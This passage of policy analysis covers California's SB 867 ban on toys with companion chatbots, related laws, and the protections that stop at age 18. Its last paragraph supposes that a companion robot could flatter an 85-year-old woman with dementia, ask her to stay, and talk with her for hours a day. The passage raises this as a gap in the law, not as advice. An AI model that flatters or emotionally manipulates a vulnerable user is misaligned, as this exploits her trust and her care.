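California has mostly given up on specifying good behaviour for toys. Senate Bill 867 bans the manufacture and sale of toys that contain a companion chatbot, and defines a toy as a physical product for play by children under 16. According to National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety* (2026), the ban starts in January 2027, and adding filters, parental controls or time limits doesn't exempt a toy. A manufacturer can sell the toy only if it removes whatever makes it a companion. GovBuddy's *SB 867* gives an expiry date of 1 January 2031.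 *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, justifies the ban with findings that such toys would discuss sexually explicit topics in depth. New York legislators have advanced a bill for a five-year moratorium.

The ban uses the definition in Senate Bill 243, so it also supports the view that having a body doesn't exempt a robot from that law. A talking robot like Moxie, which taught young children through play, would probably be illegal to sell in California until 2031. A robot for an older person wouldn't be a toy, but a family robot might be, depending on how its maker designed and advertised it.

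These protections stop at age 18. A woman of 85 with dementia may be as easily misled as a child about whether a robot cares for her, and at least as likely to rely on it. Yet its maker could let it flatter her, ask her to stay, and talk with her for ten hours a day without breaking any of the rules in the table. Adam's Law allows an operator to give every user the child protections instead of determining anyone's age. That would give her a more honest robot with a two-hour limit, but it would also switch off the memory that lets the robot ask how her back is.
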